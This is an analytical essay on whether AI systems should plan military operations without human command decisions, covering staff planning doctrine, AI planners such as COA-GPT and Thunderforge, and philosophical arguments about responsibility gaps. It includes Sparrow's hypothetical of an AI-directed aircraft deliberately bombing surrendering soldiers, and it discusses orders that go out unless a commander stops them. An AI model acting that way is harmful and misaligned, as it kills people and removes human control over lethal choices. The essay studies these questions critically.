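# Should AI systems plan military operations without human command decisions?

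## How an operation is planned and where the commander decides

A military operation is a set of actions directed at one objective under one commander. Before it starts, the commander and a staff of specialist officers study the situation, work out several ways of reaching the objective, pick one and write the orders. A candidate plan that is detailed enough to compare with the others is called a course of action. The commander alone decides the objective and its priority, what risk to accept, which course of action to approve and what order to give. These choices are called command decisions.

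The US Department of Defense was interested in AI for command as early as the 1960s, according to E-International Relations (2022), and in the 1980s its research agency DARPA began a decade of work on systems meant to help commanders understand a battle. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now draft a whole course of action in seconds. An AI planner is an AI system that drafts, compares or recommends courses of action or orders. Many officers and philosophers object that such a system must never make a consequential decision, because nobody can hold it accountable and it lacks experience and ethical judgement. How much this objection rules out depends on where in the planning the consequential decisions are made.

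### Seven steps and a road through a town

The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a December 2020 reference guide for staff officers, divides planning into seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, comparison, approval, and orders production. Other forces use similar processes. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean proposal for automating planning, groups the process into four stages: mission analysis, development, analysis, and decision.

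Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to open the road through a town within 72 hours so that trucks carrying food and medicine can reach a cut-off district on the far side. (One of the Army's sample mission statements is similar, with a brigade securing a route for humanitarian supplies.) An armed group holds several buildings beside the town's only bridge. A clinic and a market stand on the main street, and most of the residents have stayed.

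During receipt of mission, the staff mostly prepares by collecting maps, higher orders and current figures for fuel and troops. The commander already has to decide how to use the available time. Army rules have a headquarters leave at least two-thirds of it to subordinate units, which also have to plan and prepare, so the brigade staff gets 24 hours. The commander also gives initial guidance, which can include a list of things the staff should not spend time on, and the staff sends a first warning order to the battalions. If the commander puts a detour south of the town on that list, the plan that would harm residents least may be ruled out before anyone has drawn it up.

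In mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires and what the situation allows. Intelligence officers study the enemy, the terrain, the weather and civilian life in the town. Other officers list the tasks stated in the order and those it implies, such as clearing mines from the road. They also note the limits on the brigade, including law and rules of engagement, and the assumptions needed for planning. The U.S. Army warns that an unstated assumption may be more dangerous than a stated one that proves wrong. For example, if everyone silently assumes that the residents will flee when they hear the vehicles, nobody will plan for residents who stay.

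The staff then brings its drafts to the commander, who approves a statement of the problem, a statement of the mission and a short list (usually ten items or fewer) of the information needed for later decisions. The commander also sets out the commander's intent, a brief account of the purpose and the desired result, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. The wording of the problem statement matters because, according to the Army's guide, "how the problem is formulated leads to particular solutions." In the town, "an armed group blocks the bridge" points towards an attack, while "a district has run out of food" leaves room for a detour or a negotiated truce.

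Planners also consider risk at this stage. Under the Army's rules, identifying, mitigating and accepting risk is a function of command, and the guide describes risk assessment as more an art than an exact science. Its scale of consequences runs from achieving every objective (low risk) to failing at the critical ones (high risk), and doesn't count harm to the people in the market. Those people are considered through the intelligence officers' study of civil considerations and through the legal limits, and someone on the staff has to work both into the plan.

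Course of action development produces the options. Say the staff draws three.

- The artillery plan shells the buildings by the bridge and sends armour down the main street at dawn. It opens the road with a day to spare and costs the brigade few soldiers. Residents near the bridge may die.
- The house-by-house plan sends infantry into the buildings without artillery. It barely meets the deadline, and more of the brigade's own soldiers die.
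- The detour has engineers build a crossing downstream. Almost nobody in the town gets hurt, but the food arrives three days late, and the commander has to ask the division for a new deadline.

Each of these shifts the danger onto a different group of people. The Army requires, among other things, that a course of action be acceptable, meaning that its cost and risk are balanced with the advantage gained. The process has no formula for how many days of hunger in the district equal one dead soldier or one dead stallholder, so somebody decides that, openly or by default.

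In course of action analysis, staff officers war-game each plan against the enemy's likely replies, find where it fails, and add branches (alternatives for when events go differently) and sequels (what follows afterwards). In the Marine Corps version, summarised in the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, the commander's evaluation criteria go into the game at the start. If those criteria are speed and the brigade's own losses, the choice of the artillery plan is already more or less settled. In the comparison step, the staff scores the plans against the criteria and recommends one.

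When people speak of "the decision", they usually mean approval. The commander selects a course of action, changes it or sends the staff back to work. Selecting a course of action means accepting its risk. In orders production, the staff turns the approved plan into an order, which the commander approves and issues. By then the commander has already made decisions about time, the problem, the mission and the criteria.

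When time is very short, the Army lets a commander rely on experience to order a single course of action and war-game it mentally. The guide's general advice for saving time is for the commander to take a larger part in the planning, because the staff then waits for fewer briefings. Companies that sell AI planners tend to suggest saving time by giving the commander a smaller part.

### What AI planners take over

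COA-GPT, a research system from the US Army's laboratory, fits most closely into the development step. To build it, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave a commercial language model a few excerpts of doctrine and told it to act as a commander's assistant. The staff types in the objective, a description of the terrain and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position, and can add a map image. The system returns courses of action, each with a name, a short explanation, a sketch and a command for every friendly unit. The user picks one and corrects it in plain language, for example by telling the system to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. After final approval, the system runs the plan several times in a simulation, for which the researchers used a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, and reports the results.

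People still set the objective, correct the plans and give the approval, but the model now does some of the weighing. It is instructed to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the rest, so it produces the first assessment of whether the expected losses are justified. The simulation score adds ten points for each unit that crosses a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracts ten for each friendly unit lost or driven back across. A plan that destroyed the market with artillery would lose no points for doing so. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), a critique by an Italian Army major, compares this score to the body counts the Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. The comparison is a little harsh for a laboratory experiment, which needed some number to rank algorithms, but it would be fair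 if a military staff used the same score to choose plans.

COA-GPT's order of events is also odd, because the 2024 design runs the simulation after the commander's approval, while the Army's routine puts the war game before it. The commander can look at the results and start again, but the first approval is based on the sketch and the explanation.

COA-GPT was still experimental in July 2026, when the Army tried it at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California. By then leaders at several levels could convey their intent by drawing on a shared map, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The programme's manager, Amar Marathe, said the Army was arming soldiers with AI, not replacing them. The laboratory lists how such a system changes a planning staff's duties as a question for future work.

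Thunderforge works at a much higher level. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025. Anduril and Microsoft are partners, and the first users are to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) quotes the official description of its intended uses as "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment". At that level the staff is deciding which of many towns gets the engineers. According to MeriTalk, AI agents, which are programs that carry out chains of tasks with little supervision, are meant to simulate war games and refine the proposed courses of action, so the system covers both the development and the analysis of those courses of action.

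*Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes a more ambitious use of AI, in which agents will run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions and "living plans" will repair themselves as the battle changes. Both authors are from Scale AI, a vendor that intends to build these systems. In the paper, a commander still makes the decision, using the simulations as support. The paper does not say who approves a repair, even though a repair can be a new course of action that puts new people at risk, as it would if the bridge fell and the plan switched to a crossing beside the clinic.

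The Maven Smart System, a US military platform for analysing intelligence, is used earlier, in mission analysis and target selection. Citing press reports, Park and colleagues write that Anthropic's language model Claude helps analyse intelligence and rank potential targets in Maven during real operations. The staff still has to check the ranked list and decide what to do about it. Gallitelli repeats a claim that brigades with Maven matched the targeting performance of the 2003 Iraq war with 20 soldiers instead of 2,000. If that is roughly right, the remaining 20 cannot redo the system's work by hand.

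According to their builders and users, none of these systems selects the plan and issues the order. Some military writers want systems to do this. Gallitelli writes that the US colonel Michael Farmer aims to run the entire process semi-autonomously, including selecting the best course of action as the situation changes. Gallitelli also cites a report that a Russian military institute is working on an automated command system that generates battle plans and finds the best one.

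### Four arrangements

Much of the disagreement over AI planning comes from people using the same phrase for different divisions of labour between humans and AI. Asking what happens if no human acts helps distinguish these arrangements.

| Arrangement | In the town | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts | The system writes several plans. Officers rework them and the commander chooses. | No order goes out |
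| AI recommends | The system puts the artillery plan first and gives reasons. The commander accepts or refuses. | No order goes out |
| AI decides unless stopped | The system selects the artillery plan and will send the order at 0400. The commander can cancel it. | The order goes out |
| AI decides alone | The system selects the plan and sends the order. Nobody is in a position to stop it first. | The order goes out |

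A human is "in the loop" when AI drafts or recommends and nothing proceeds until a person approves it. A human is "on the loop" when AI decides unless stopped, and a person supervises and can intervene. In practice, the terms are ambiguous. Tadross and Jonker want to move commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop", by which commanders would stop manually reviewing every packet of data but still set strategic intent. That description could fit a commander who approves every plan or one who approves none.

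This report examines the claim that an AI system should not make command decisions, whether it decides alone or a person can veto its decisions. The claim does not forbid an army from having a model draft ten plans for the town if the commander then argues over them with the staff and chooses one.

### How a recommendation can turn into a decision

That boundary is less firm than the table suggests, because a decision comes at the end of a process that shapes it. E-International Relations compares this to cooking, where swapping nutmeg for chilli powder early on changes the final dish. If an AI system supplies the inputs to a decision, humans may have lost some control before the commander is asked to decide.

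In one scenario for the town, a system ranks the buildings by the bridge as the most important targets and marks the market quarter as empty. An AI planner receives that picture with the objective "destroy the armed group and take the bridge" and offers three plans, all of them assaults. A simulation that counts vehicles and soldiers ranks the artillery plan highest. The commander has ten minutes, reads the summary and approves. This is formally a human decision, but the commander has not weighed the detour, which was not among the options, or the danger to the people in the market, whom the screen did not show. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects experience from exercises and operations, observes that in ordinary human planning, early errors become "increasingly problematic as planning continues".

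AI planners might also give commanders more options. Gallitelli estimates that a human staff usually manages two or three courses of action. COA-GPT could generate dozens, and one of them might be a detour that tired officers overlooked. This is a real advantage, but all the options start from the same objective and the same picture of the enemy, so having more of them does not help a commander who has defined the problem wrongly.

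Approval can also become a formality through habit. If a commander accepts the top recommendation every time, removing the approval step would not change any orders, and "AI recommends" produces the same results as "AI decides unless stopped". A high approval rate doesn't prove that approval has become a formality, since the plans may be good. The better test is whether the commander had the time and knowledge to choose otherwise.

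An AI system can also take over a command decision in a less obvious way, through decision points, the moments when a commander expects to make a key choice during the operation. Staffs write these into the plan in advance, often as a table with entries such as "if the enemy destroys the bridge, switch to the downstream crossing." Tracking whether the conditions hold is hard in the confusion of a battle, which makes it an attractive job for an AI system. If the system reports that a condition is met and the prepared order goes out automatically, the commander approved the rule, perhaps two days earlier, but the system determined that it applied.

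Human staffs also shape their commanders' choices. They draft the mission statement, leave out the options they think hopeless and recommend a winner. Complaints about this are older than AI planners. Vego (2018), in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process*, contrasts the modern routine with the traditional estimate of the situation, in which the commander had the central role. The U.S. Army's 2023 handbook, *Military Decision-Making Process*, aims to correct bad planning habits seen in exercises and stresses that the process needs the commander's involvement. Shaping the commander's options therefore can't by itself be the objection to AI, because the same objection would apply to human staffs. With a human staff, however, a commander who doubts that a market is empty can ask the intelligence officer who marked it as empty, and that officer is accountable for the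 judgment.

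## The argument that an AI system cannot be held accountable for a plan

Suppose the market quarter was not empty after all. The commander approved the artillery plan that the AI planner had ranked first, and the shells killed eleven people. Their families want to know who decided this and why. If an intelligence officer had marked the quarter as empty, the army could make that officer explain the mistake and, if it was serious, reprimand or court-martial them, but nobody can do that to software.

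In its shortest form, the argument against letting software decide runs as follows.

1. A consequential decision, such as a choice about whom to put in danger, needs someone who can answer for it.
2. An AI system cannot answer for a decision, and nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it.
3. Therefore an AI system may not be the one that decides.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because people sometimes answer for decisions they did not make, as a minister does for a department. The argument also needs the premise that when an AI system makes a decision, no human can fairly answer for it either. If that is true, letting the system decide leaves nobody responsible for the deaths in the market. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone should answer although it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Most of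 the dispute is about whether such gaps exist.

### Where the gap is supposed to come from

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary rule that whoever controls a machine is responsible for what it does. A manual tells the user what a machine will do, and a user who follows it takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A person has control in this sense only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives.

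Matthias argued that machines that learn break the rule for assigning responsibility. One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Neural networks add to the problem because nobody can inspect one to see what it has stored or, more importantly, what it has failed to store. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them.

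COA-GPT, the US Army laboratory's planner, runs on a commercial language model that was trained before the staff typed in the objective, so the point about learning on the job applies to it only weakly. The point about opacity applies fully, as does Matthias's reply to people who would have an expert check every output. He was writing about a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, and he observed that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. In his view, supervision also fails when the machine has information that the supervisor lacks or works too fast for the supervisor to follow. An AI planner that draws on thousands of reports and compares dozens of plans in a minute could meet both conditions.

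Sparrow (2007) applied this worry to war in *Killer Robots*. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this the classic statement of the argument. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

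Sparrow gives several reasons for thinking that someone must be responsible for deaths in war. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they were killed. His practical reason is that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the criminals, and wars would become worse as a result. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects to ways of fighting that typically make it impossible to find a responsible person, and he thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who steps on them.

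### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow then argues that none of the candidates can be held responsible. He is writing about weapons that choose their own targets, and his reasoning doesn't always apply to systems that write plans.

Sparrow excuses the programmers for two reasons. First, they may have disclosed that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the people who deploy it anyway take on the risk. Second, a system that learns will make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He makes an exception for negligence, which could cover a great deal in the case of AI planners. The score in COA-GPT's simulation counts military units but not civilians. If a vendor sold a planner with such a score and it ranked the artillery plan first, the ranking would result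 from the score people chose, not from the system's autonomy. If the vendor had documented the omission, responsibility would pass to whoever used the planner anyway. Sparrow's reasoning works better for errors that nobody can trace to a design choice, as when a language model mistakes a clinic for a supply depot and no engineer can reconstruct why.

The commander's responsibility is harder to settle. An officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place because he or she accepted that risk. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons are different because they choose their targets, and that the more a machine's choices are its own, the less fair it is to punish the officer for them. But he admits that the sense in which the machine "could" choose the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious". This is a weakness in his argument, because he excuses the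 commander on the grounds that the machine chooses.

The aircraft in Sparrow's example selects its target when nobody can intervene, but a commander can read a plan, question it and refuse it. As long as the AI system only drafts or recommends, nothing happens until the commander approves. Sparrow accepted that human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term. He expected armies to drop the requirement because combat would become too fast for people and because the enemy can jam the link to the operator. A brigade staff with 24 hours to plan is under less of this pressure than a fighter pilot, though companies do advertise the speed of their AI planners.

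Sparrow also noticed a version of the problem that human approval doesn't remove. A pilot sees moving icons that a computer has labelled as friend or foe, and fires at one. If the label was wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. The commander in the town is in much the same position, because he or she had full control over whether the guns fired but no idea who was in the market. With AI planners, then, the commander's lack of knowledge seems to be a bigger problem than a lack of control. Whether ignorance excuses the commander depends on whether he or she should have known better. That depends on how much time there was, whether anything about the map looked doubtful and whether anyone on the staff could have checked it. Armies already have to ask these questions when a human scout gets something wrong.

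The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it is punishment only if the robot suffers in a way that could move people to pity. It must also be possible to wrong the robot by punishing it when it is innocent. Anything that met these conditions would be a moral person, so an army that sent it into battle to spare human soldiers would still be putting moral persons at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* reopens the question of punishing machines, but the prospect of punishing an AI planner seems fairly remote. Deleting the software after the shelling would hardly satisfy the victims' families.

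An AI system can give reasons for a decision but cannot answer for it, because being answerable involves an obligation to the people harmed, which a text generator lacks. COA-GPT prints reasons for each plan, and a chatbot will produce explanations for as long as anyone asks, but neither owes anyone an explanation or loses anything if the explanation is false.

Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that the assumptions behind Sparrow's argument are incoherent. There is a tension in it. If the machine's choice is genuine enough to excuse the commander, it seems odd that it isn't genuine enough to make the machine responsible. If the machine only carries out what people built and ordered, those people are responsible. Sparrow answers that some agents fall in between, such as child soldiers, who make real decisions that their commanders don't control but are too young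 to be responsible for them. The example shows that such agents exist, but it is awkward for his conclusion. When a militia sends a twelve-year-old to fight and he shoots a farmer, most people blame the adults who armed him, and blame them more for having used a child. By analogy, an officer who hands a decision to something that cannot be responsible must also answer for handing it over.

### Owning a plan and drafting one

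Even if every step of the argument held, it would show only that an AI system cannot be held accountable for a command decision, so a person must be. It would not rule out letting the system draft the plan, and it might not even rule out letting the system select it.

Suppose a commander tosses a coin to decide which of two equally rested battalions will lead. The coin cannot be blamed, but nobody would say that the toss has opened a responsibility gap, because the commander decided to toss it and could have defended either result. Similarly, a commander could let an AI planner pick one of two similar routes for the fuel trucks. If a truck hits a mine, the commander answers for having let the planner pick.

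The choice between the artillery plan and the detour is different, partly because of the demand for accountability. If the families are entitled to reasons, "I let the system choose" is a poor answer, because it doesn't explain why the road was worth the danger to the people at the stalls. To explain that, the commander must have weighed the plans, or at least understood the system's reasoning well enough to adopt it. Accountability therefore requires more than signing the order. The person responsible for the plan must be able to defend it, regardless of who or what came up with it.

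On this reading, the argument does not rule out using an AI system to draft plans. The system could also recommend a plan, as long as the commander could give his or her own reasons for accepting it. The argument counts heavily against an arrangement in which an order goes out at a set time unless someone cancels it, because the order may then go out without anyone being able to say why the plan was better than the alternatives. Whoever set up that arrangement would still be responsible for having done so.

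The argument also applies however good the plans are, because nobody can punish an AI system whether it plans well or badly. It would rule out letting a system decide even if the system reliably chose plans that killed fewer civilians, and those civilians would probably rather be alive than have someone to blame. Sparrow treats responsibility as a condition of fighting justly, so he has a principled reason not to trade it against lives saved. His practical reason, that wars get worse when nobody can prosecute the guilty, is weaker, because it would no longer hold if such a system made wars less deadly overall. Filler (2026) firmly defends human command in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, but concedes that a commander who refuses to use an AI system that could spare civilians does not remain innocent by refusing.

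### Whether a commander who delegates is responsible

The missing premise is that no human can fairly answer for what an AI system decides. Himmelreich (2019) argues against this premise in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. He defines a responsibility gap as a case in which something that can act but cannot be morally responsible does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a person who did the same thing would have been responsible. He then argues that commanders have more control than Sparrow and Matthias allow.

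Under Himmelreich's strict test, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if without the order it would not happen in any of them. If a commander tells an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, the commander doesn't control whether it bombs one particular target, because in a slightly different situation the same order might have led it to bomb another one or none. But the commander does control whether there is a drone in the air that might bomb something. In Himmelreich's terms, the commander controls the probabilistic outcome, meaning the risk, but not the particular outcome.

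Himmelreich gives two examples to argue that this is enough. In the first, a killer starts a machine that picks one of two captives at random and kills him. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but he is obviously responsible. Because he has evil intentions and most commanders don't, Himmelreich adds a second example, about a mountain rescue. A commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the danger, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander has to explain the decision to take that risk and may owe the families an apology, even if the decision was right. Himmelreich calls this being answerable. Whether the commander is also blameworthy depends on things like the available evidence and whether the commander was reckless.

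A commander who told the AI planner to select a plan and send it at 0400 chose to let some plan go out, with whatever danger it brought, but did not choose to shell the market. On Himmelreich's account, the commander is answerable for taking that risk. This seems right, but Himmelreich addresses only control. He sets aside the separate condition that a responsible person must have known enough, which is the condition AI planners make hard to meet. His claim also covers only commanders who had a real choice about using the system. If the division orders its brigades to follow the planner's output, the division is taking the risk.

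Armed forces have some practice in assigning responsibility. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues against Sparrow that the chain of command already offers a way to determine who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Filler gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when the crew negligently causes a collision. The US Navy relieves her of command anyway, because commanders have to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision. Some philosophers similarly argue that the knowledge condition for responsibility can be met by tracing a harm back to an earlier choice. On their view, a commander who skipped the briefing on the planner's blind spots, and so trusted its map of the market, can be responsible for the deaths because of that neglect.

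Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2025) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. In the town, one could name the commander, the officer who typed in the objective, the intelligence section that passed on the map, the division that imposed the planner, the officials who bought it and the company that wrote the score. This list is more realistic than Sparrow's three candidates, but it isn't very comforting to the families, since each party on it can blame another.

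Other critics question whether a responsibility gap would be so bad. Himmelreich suspects it might not be, because his definition also covers harm done by animals, and few people see a moral crisis when a bear mauls a hiker and nobody is responsible. *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022), from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, suggests that in some areas the wish to blame someone may be better overcome than satisfied. That is easy to accept when the harm is a missed meeting, but blame is probably worth keeping in war, because armies and courts use it to restrain people who have both the means and the motive to kill.

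### Whether someone can accept the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. For example, a general could sign for every plan that an AI planner issues in the next six months, as a condition of holding the command. The general would then be accountable if one of those plans led to the shelling of a market.

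Whether this is fair depends on what the general is signing up for, since accountability consists of several things that don't always go together.

The general can certainly promise to tell the families and the public what happened, open the records and explain why the army used the system. This is a burden, but it presupposes no guilt. A well-known example in philosophy is the lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. In a book about a new puzzle he calls the "Lorry Driver Paradox", Kiener (2025) defends what he calls strict moral answerability as the best solution. He also describes taking responsibility as a normative power, meaning that people can change what they owe others by declaring it, much as they do by promising. This fits the general well, except that a general who never understood how the planner weighed harm to civilians can explain why the army bought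 it but not why it selected the artillery plan.

Repair doesn't require fault either, since the state can pay for the funerals, treat the wounded and rebuild the stalls without finding a culprit. Matthias points out that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. So there need never be a gap in repair, whatever one thinks about the other parts of accountability. An army that uses AI planners could commit in advance to compensating the people its plans harm.

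A general does not become blameworthy merely by signing a form that accepts responsibility for an AI planner. If the general took every reasonable precaution and the planner still failed in a way nobody could foresee, blaming the general is a mistake despite the signature. A careless general deserves blame with or without it. The act of signing could itself be the fault, however. A general who accepts responsibility for a system without knowing when it fails, and then lets it choose whom to shell, has been reckless. The general deserves blame for the deaths because of that recklessness, and the form is only good evidence of it.

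Punishment raises the stakes further. Legal systems do sometimes convict people without proof of fault, but they mostly do so for lesser offences that carry little stigma, and killing civilians is nothing like selling spoiled milk. Sparrow saw the problem in 2007, when he wrote that holding officers responsible for what they could not control protects the enemy's dead at the price of injustice to one's own officers. Consent would soften this only if officers could really refuse, and a colonel who has to accept the planner or give up the brigade is not very free. (Command responsibility, a commander's legal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under his or her control, has conditions of its own.)

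Accepting responsibility in advance can oblige a person to explain an error and repair the harm, but it doesn't justify blaming or punishing someone who lacked both control and understanding. The remaining responsibility gap is fairly narrow. It covers cases where everyone was careful but the system still made an error that would have been culpable in a human officer, such as marking a market as empty on evidence no competent analyst would accept. How often this happens is an empirical question that the philosophers in this debate don't try to answer.

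### Machine output as moral cover

Filler, in a chapter published by a US defence institute for Asia-Pacific security, thinks any responsibility gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, because responsibility follows authority and delegating a task doesn't delegate responsibility for it. He thinks the debate over gaps is misdirected, and worries instead that commanders who are plainly responsible will stop feeling that they are. He calls AI a potential "moral car wash", from which leaders emerge feeling that the violence was technically authorised and not their own doing.

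Filler says this happens through the division of work. One system gathers data, another classifies it, a third attaches a confidence score and a fourth recommends an action. The people involved can all think of themselves as technical contributors. The commander at the end approves a number, and can say afterwards that the system had rated the risk as acceptable. Filler adds that blame then tends to fall on operators who had no practical chance to intervene, while senior leaders plead that they lacked knowledge or control.

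Commanders have long been able to excuse a decision by saying "my staff recommended it." But an AI planner differs from a human staff in two ways. First, its output looks exact and impartial, and Giordano and Annett (2026) warn in *Controlling Command* that this illusion of precision and neutrality can mask moral disengagement. Second, an AI planner has no career to lose, whereas a staff officer who recommends a reckless plan shares the blame for it and so has a personal reason to speak up about its risks. Filler warns that officers may feel less responsible when a machine has made the recommendation, but his chapter does not measure how much less.

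AI systems can also make it harder to evade accountability. Filler points out that they can record the information behind a decision and the options someone rejected far more objectively than people under stress can. Such a record doesn't make anyone accountable by itself, but it gives investigators evidence. In the town example, it might show that the detour was third on the list and that the commander looked at it for eight seconds.

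The same record could push commanders to approve the system's plans. If a commander overrules the system and loses thirty soldiers, the record proves that they ignored its recommendation. A commander who follows the recommendation and kills eleven residents can cite the ranking in their defence. If the army only investigates commanders who overrule the system, the others will learn to agree with it.

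Rules about responsibility can have this effect too. *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process* (Nalin and Tripodi, 2023) proposes that armies classify AI systems by technical, ethical and cultural criteria, so that everyone knows which system suits which mission. A chain of command that deliberately used a different system would be responsible for an unethical result. If it used the right system and the result was still unexpectedly bad, the case would count as a human decision made in good faith. The proposal gives commanders a reason to choose their tools carefully, but they could also use a system's certification as an excuse. Filler describes an algorithm trained on cities that reliably flags certain behaviour as hostile. In the countryside, civilians ordinarily behave this way, so a person who relies on the certificate there has failed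 even though the algorithm works exactly as certified. A fair good-faith rule would therefore also have to take into account what the commander did with the plan once the right system had produced it.

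## The argument that planning needs experience and ethical judgement

A commander who can answer for a plan may still have chosen a bad one. The other half of the case against AI planners is that they lack situated judgement, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and weigh it, using experience as well as rules. In the town, an officer with situated judgement would see an empty market on the map, remember that tomorrow is market day, and ask who checked.

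Unlike the accountability argument, this one largely concerns what AI systems can't do, so it could go out of date. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) calls this a major problem for any regulation based on the technology of its time. A better system could refute some forms of the argument but not others. Some forms also assume that an AI system follows hand-written rules, which is not how language models work.

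### Whether anyone can write moral judgement down

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that no engineer could fix. Danaher summarises their argument in a blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015). The three philosophers argue that because programmers give a machine step-by-step instructions, it could exercise moral judgement only if someone reduced that judgement to an exhaustive list of principles. They conclude that no machine can exercise moral judgement, because no such list is possible.

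The three mostly argue that no such list is possible. They cite John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that general principles play no part in moral judgement. Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, which officers still study, thought something similar about command. Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) opens with his remark that "talent and genius operate outside the rules".

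Suppose a brigade bans artillery fire within 300 metres of a clinic. An armed group then sets up a mortar in the yard of a clinic that the doctors left last week, and forty people shelter in a warehouse that isn't on any list of protected sites. The staff can write an exception for the clinic and extend the rule to the warehouse, but they will have to change it again by the next morning.

McDowell's point is a good objection to the points system in COA-GPT's simulation, which is a very crude moral code. But the language model that writes the plans has no such code, because nobody gave it a list of principles for weighing lives. Danaher made this reply in 2015, pointing out that a machine can infer its own principles from large sets of sample cases. The programmer then writes rules for learning rather than for conduct. A language model does still execute billions of instructions, but they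 are arithmetic, and are no more a moral code than the chemistry of an officer's brain is.

Bellaby (2021) similarly argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents, because their coding restricts them. The same reply applies to his argument wherever nobody has coded the ethics.

So the argument fails against language models, whatever its merits against older systems, and only tests can show how well such models judge. But if nobody can write down what good moral judgement is, nobody can write the specification that an AI planner has to meet. An army can check whether a truck carries ten tonnes, but it can't check in the same way whether a planner gives the people in the market their due weight. Armies have the same difficulty with officers, so they watch them for many years before giving them a brigade, whereas a vendor may replace a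 language model several times in one year.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that even if a machine could one day choose as well as a person, deploying it would be wrong because it could not act for the right reasons. A soldier may hold fire because the people in front of him are surrendering, whereas a machine would do so because of a number it had calculated. On their view, that is not a moral reason even if the number is always right. They compare such a machine with a sociopath who obeys every rule of war but doesn't care about anything the rules protect, and most people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited sociopaths.

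Danaher tests the objection with hypothetical figures. A soldier with sound moral judgement, who is slow and misreads the field, picks an inappropriate target 20% of the time, while a machine with no moral reasons does so 5% of the time. This makes it hard to prefer the soldier. Purves and his colleagues accept some of this, since they treat the lack of right reasons as a serious consideration that large enough gains could outweigh. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers whether a weapon that cannot act for wrong reasons may be preferable to troops who might. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues that the objection is unsound.

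This objection already grants that machines may produce better plans, so better plans could not refute it. It doesn't depend on rules either, but it does assume that a machine has no reasons of its own. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins give a strong version of this assumption in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, where they hold that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life. That is plausible, but now that a system can print moral reasons on request, it is harder to say what would count as evidence for or against it.

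The objection applies less to planning than to weapons. If an AI planner lists a detour because it saves ammunition, and the commander chooses it because it spares the residents, the brigade takes the detour for a good reason. The system's lack of moral reasons becomes a moral problem when the system itself chooses the plan.

They can also become a practical problem, because the commander's intent is a statement of reasons. A lieutenant who finds the downstream bank mined needs to know whether the commander chose the detour to protect the town or to save shells. An AI system can write a fluent paragraph of intent. The lieutenant may find it somewhat useful, but could be relying on a purpose that nobody had when choosing the plan.

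### Practical wisdom and having something at stake

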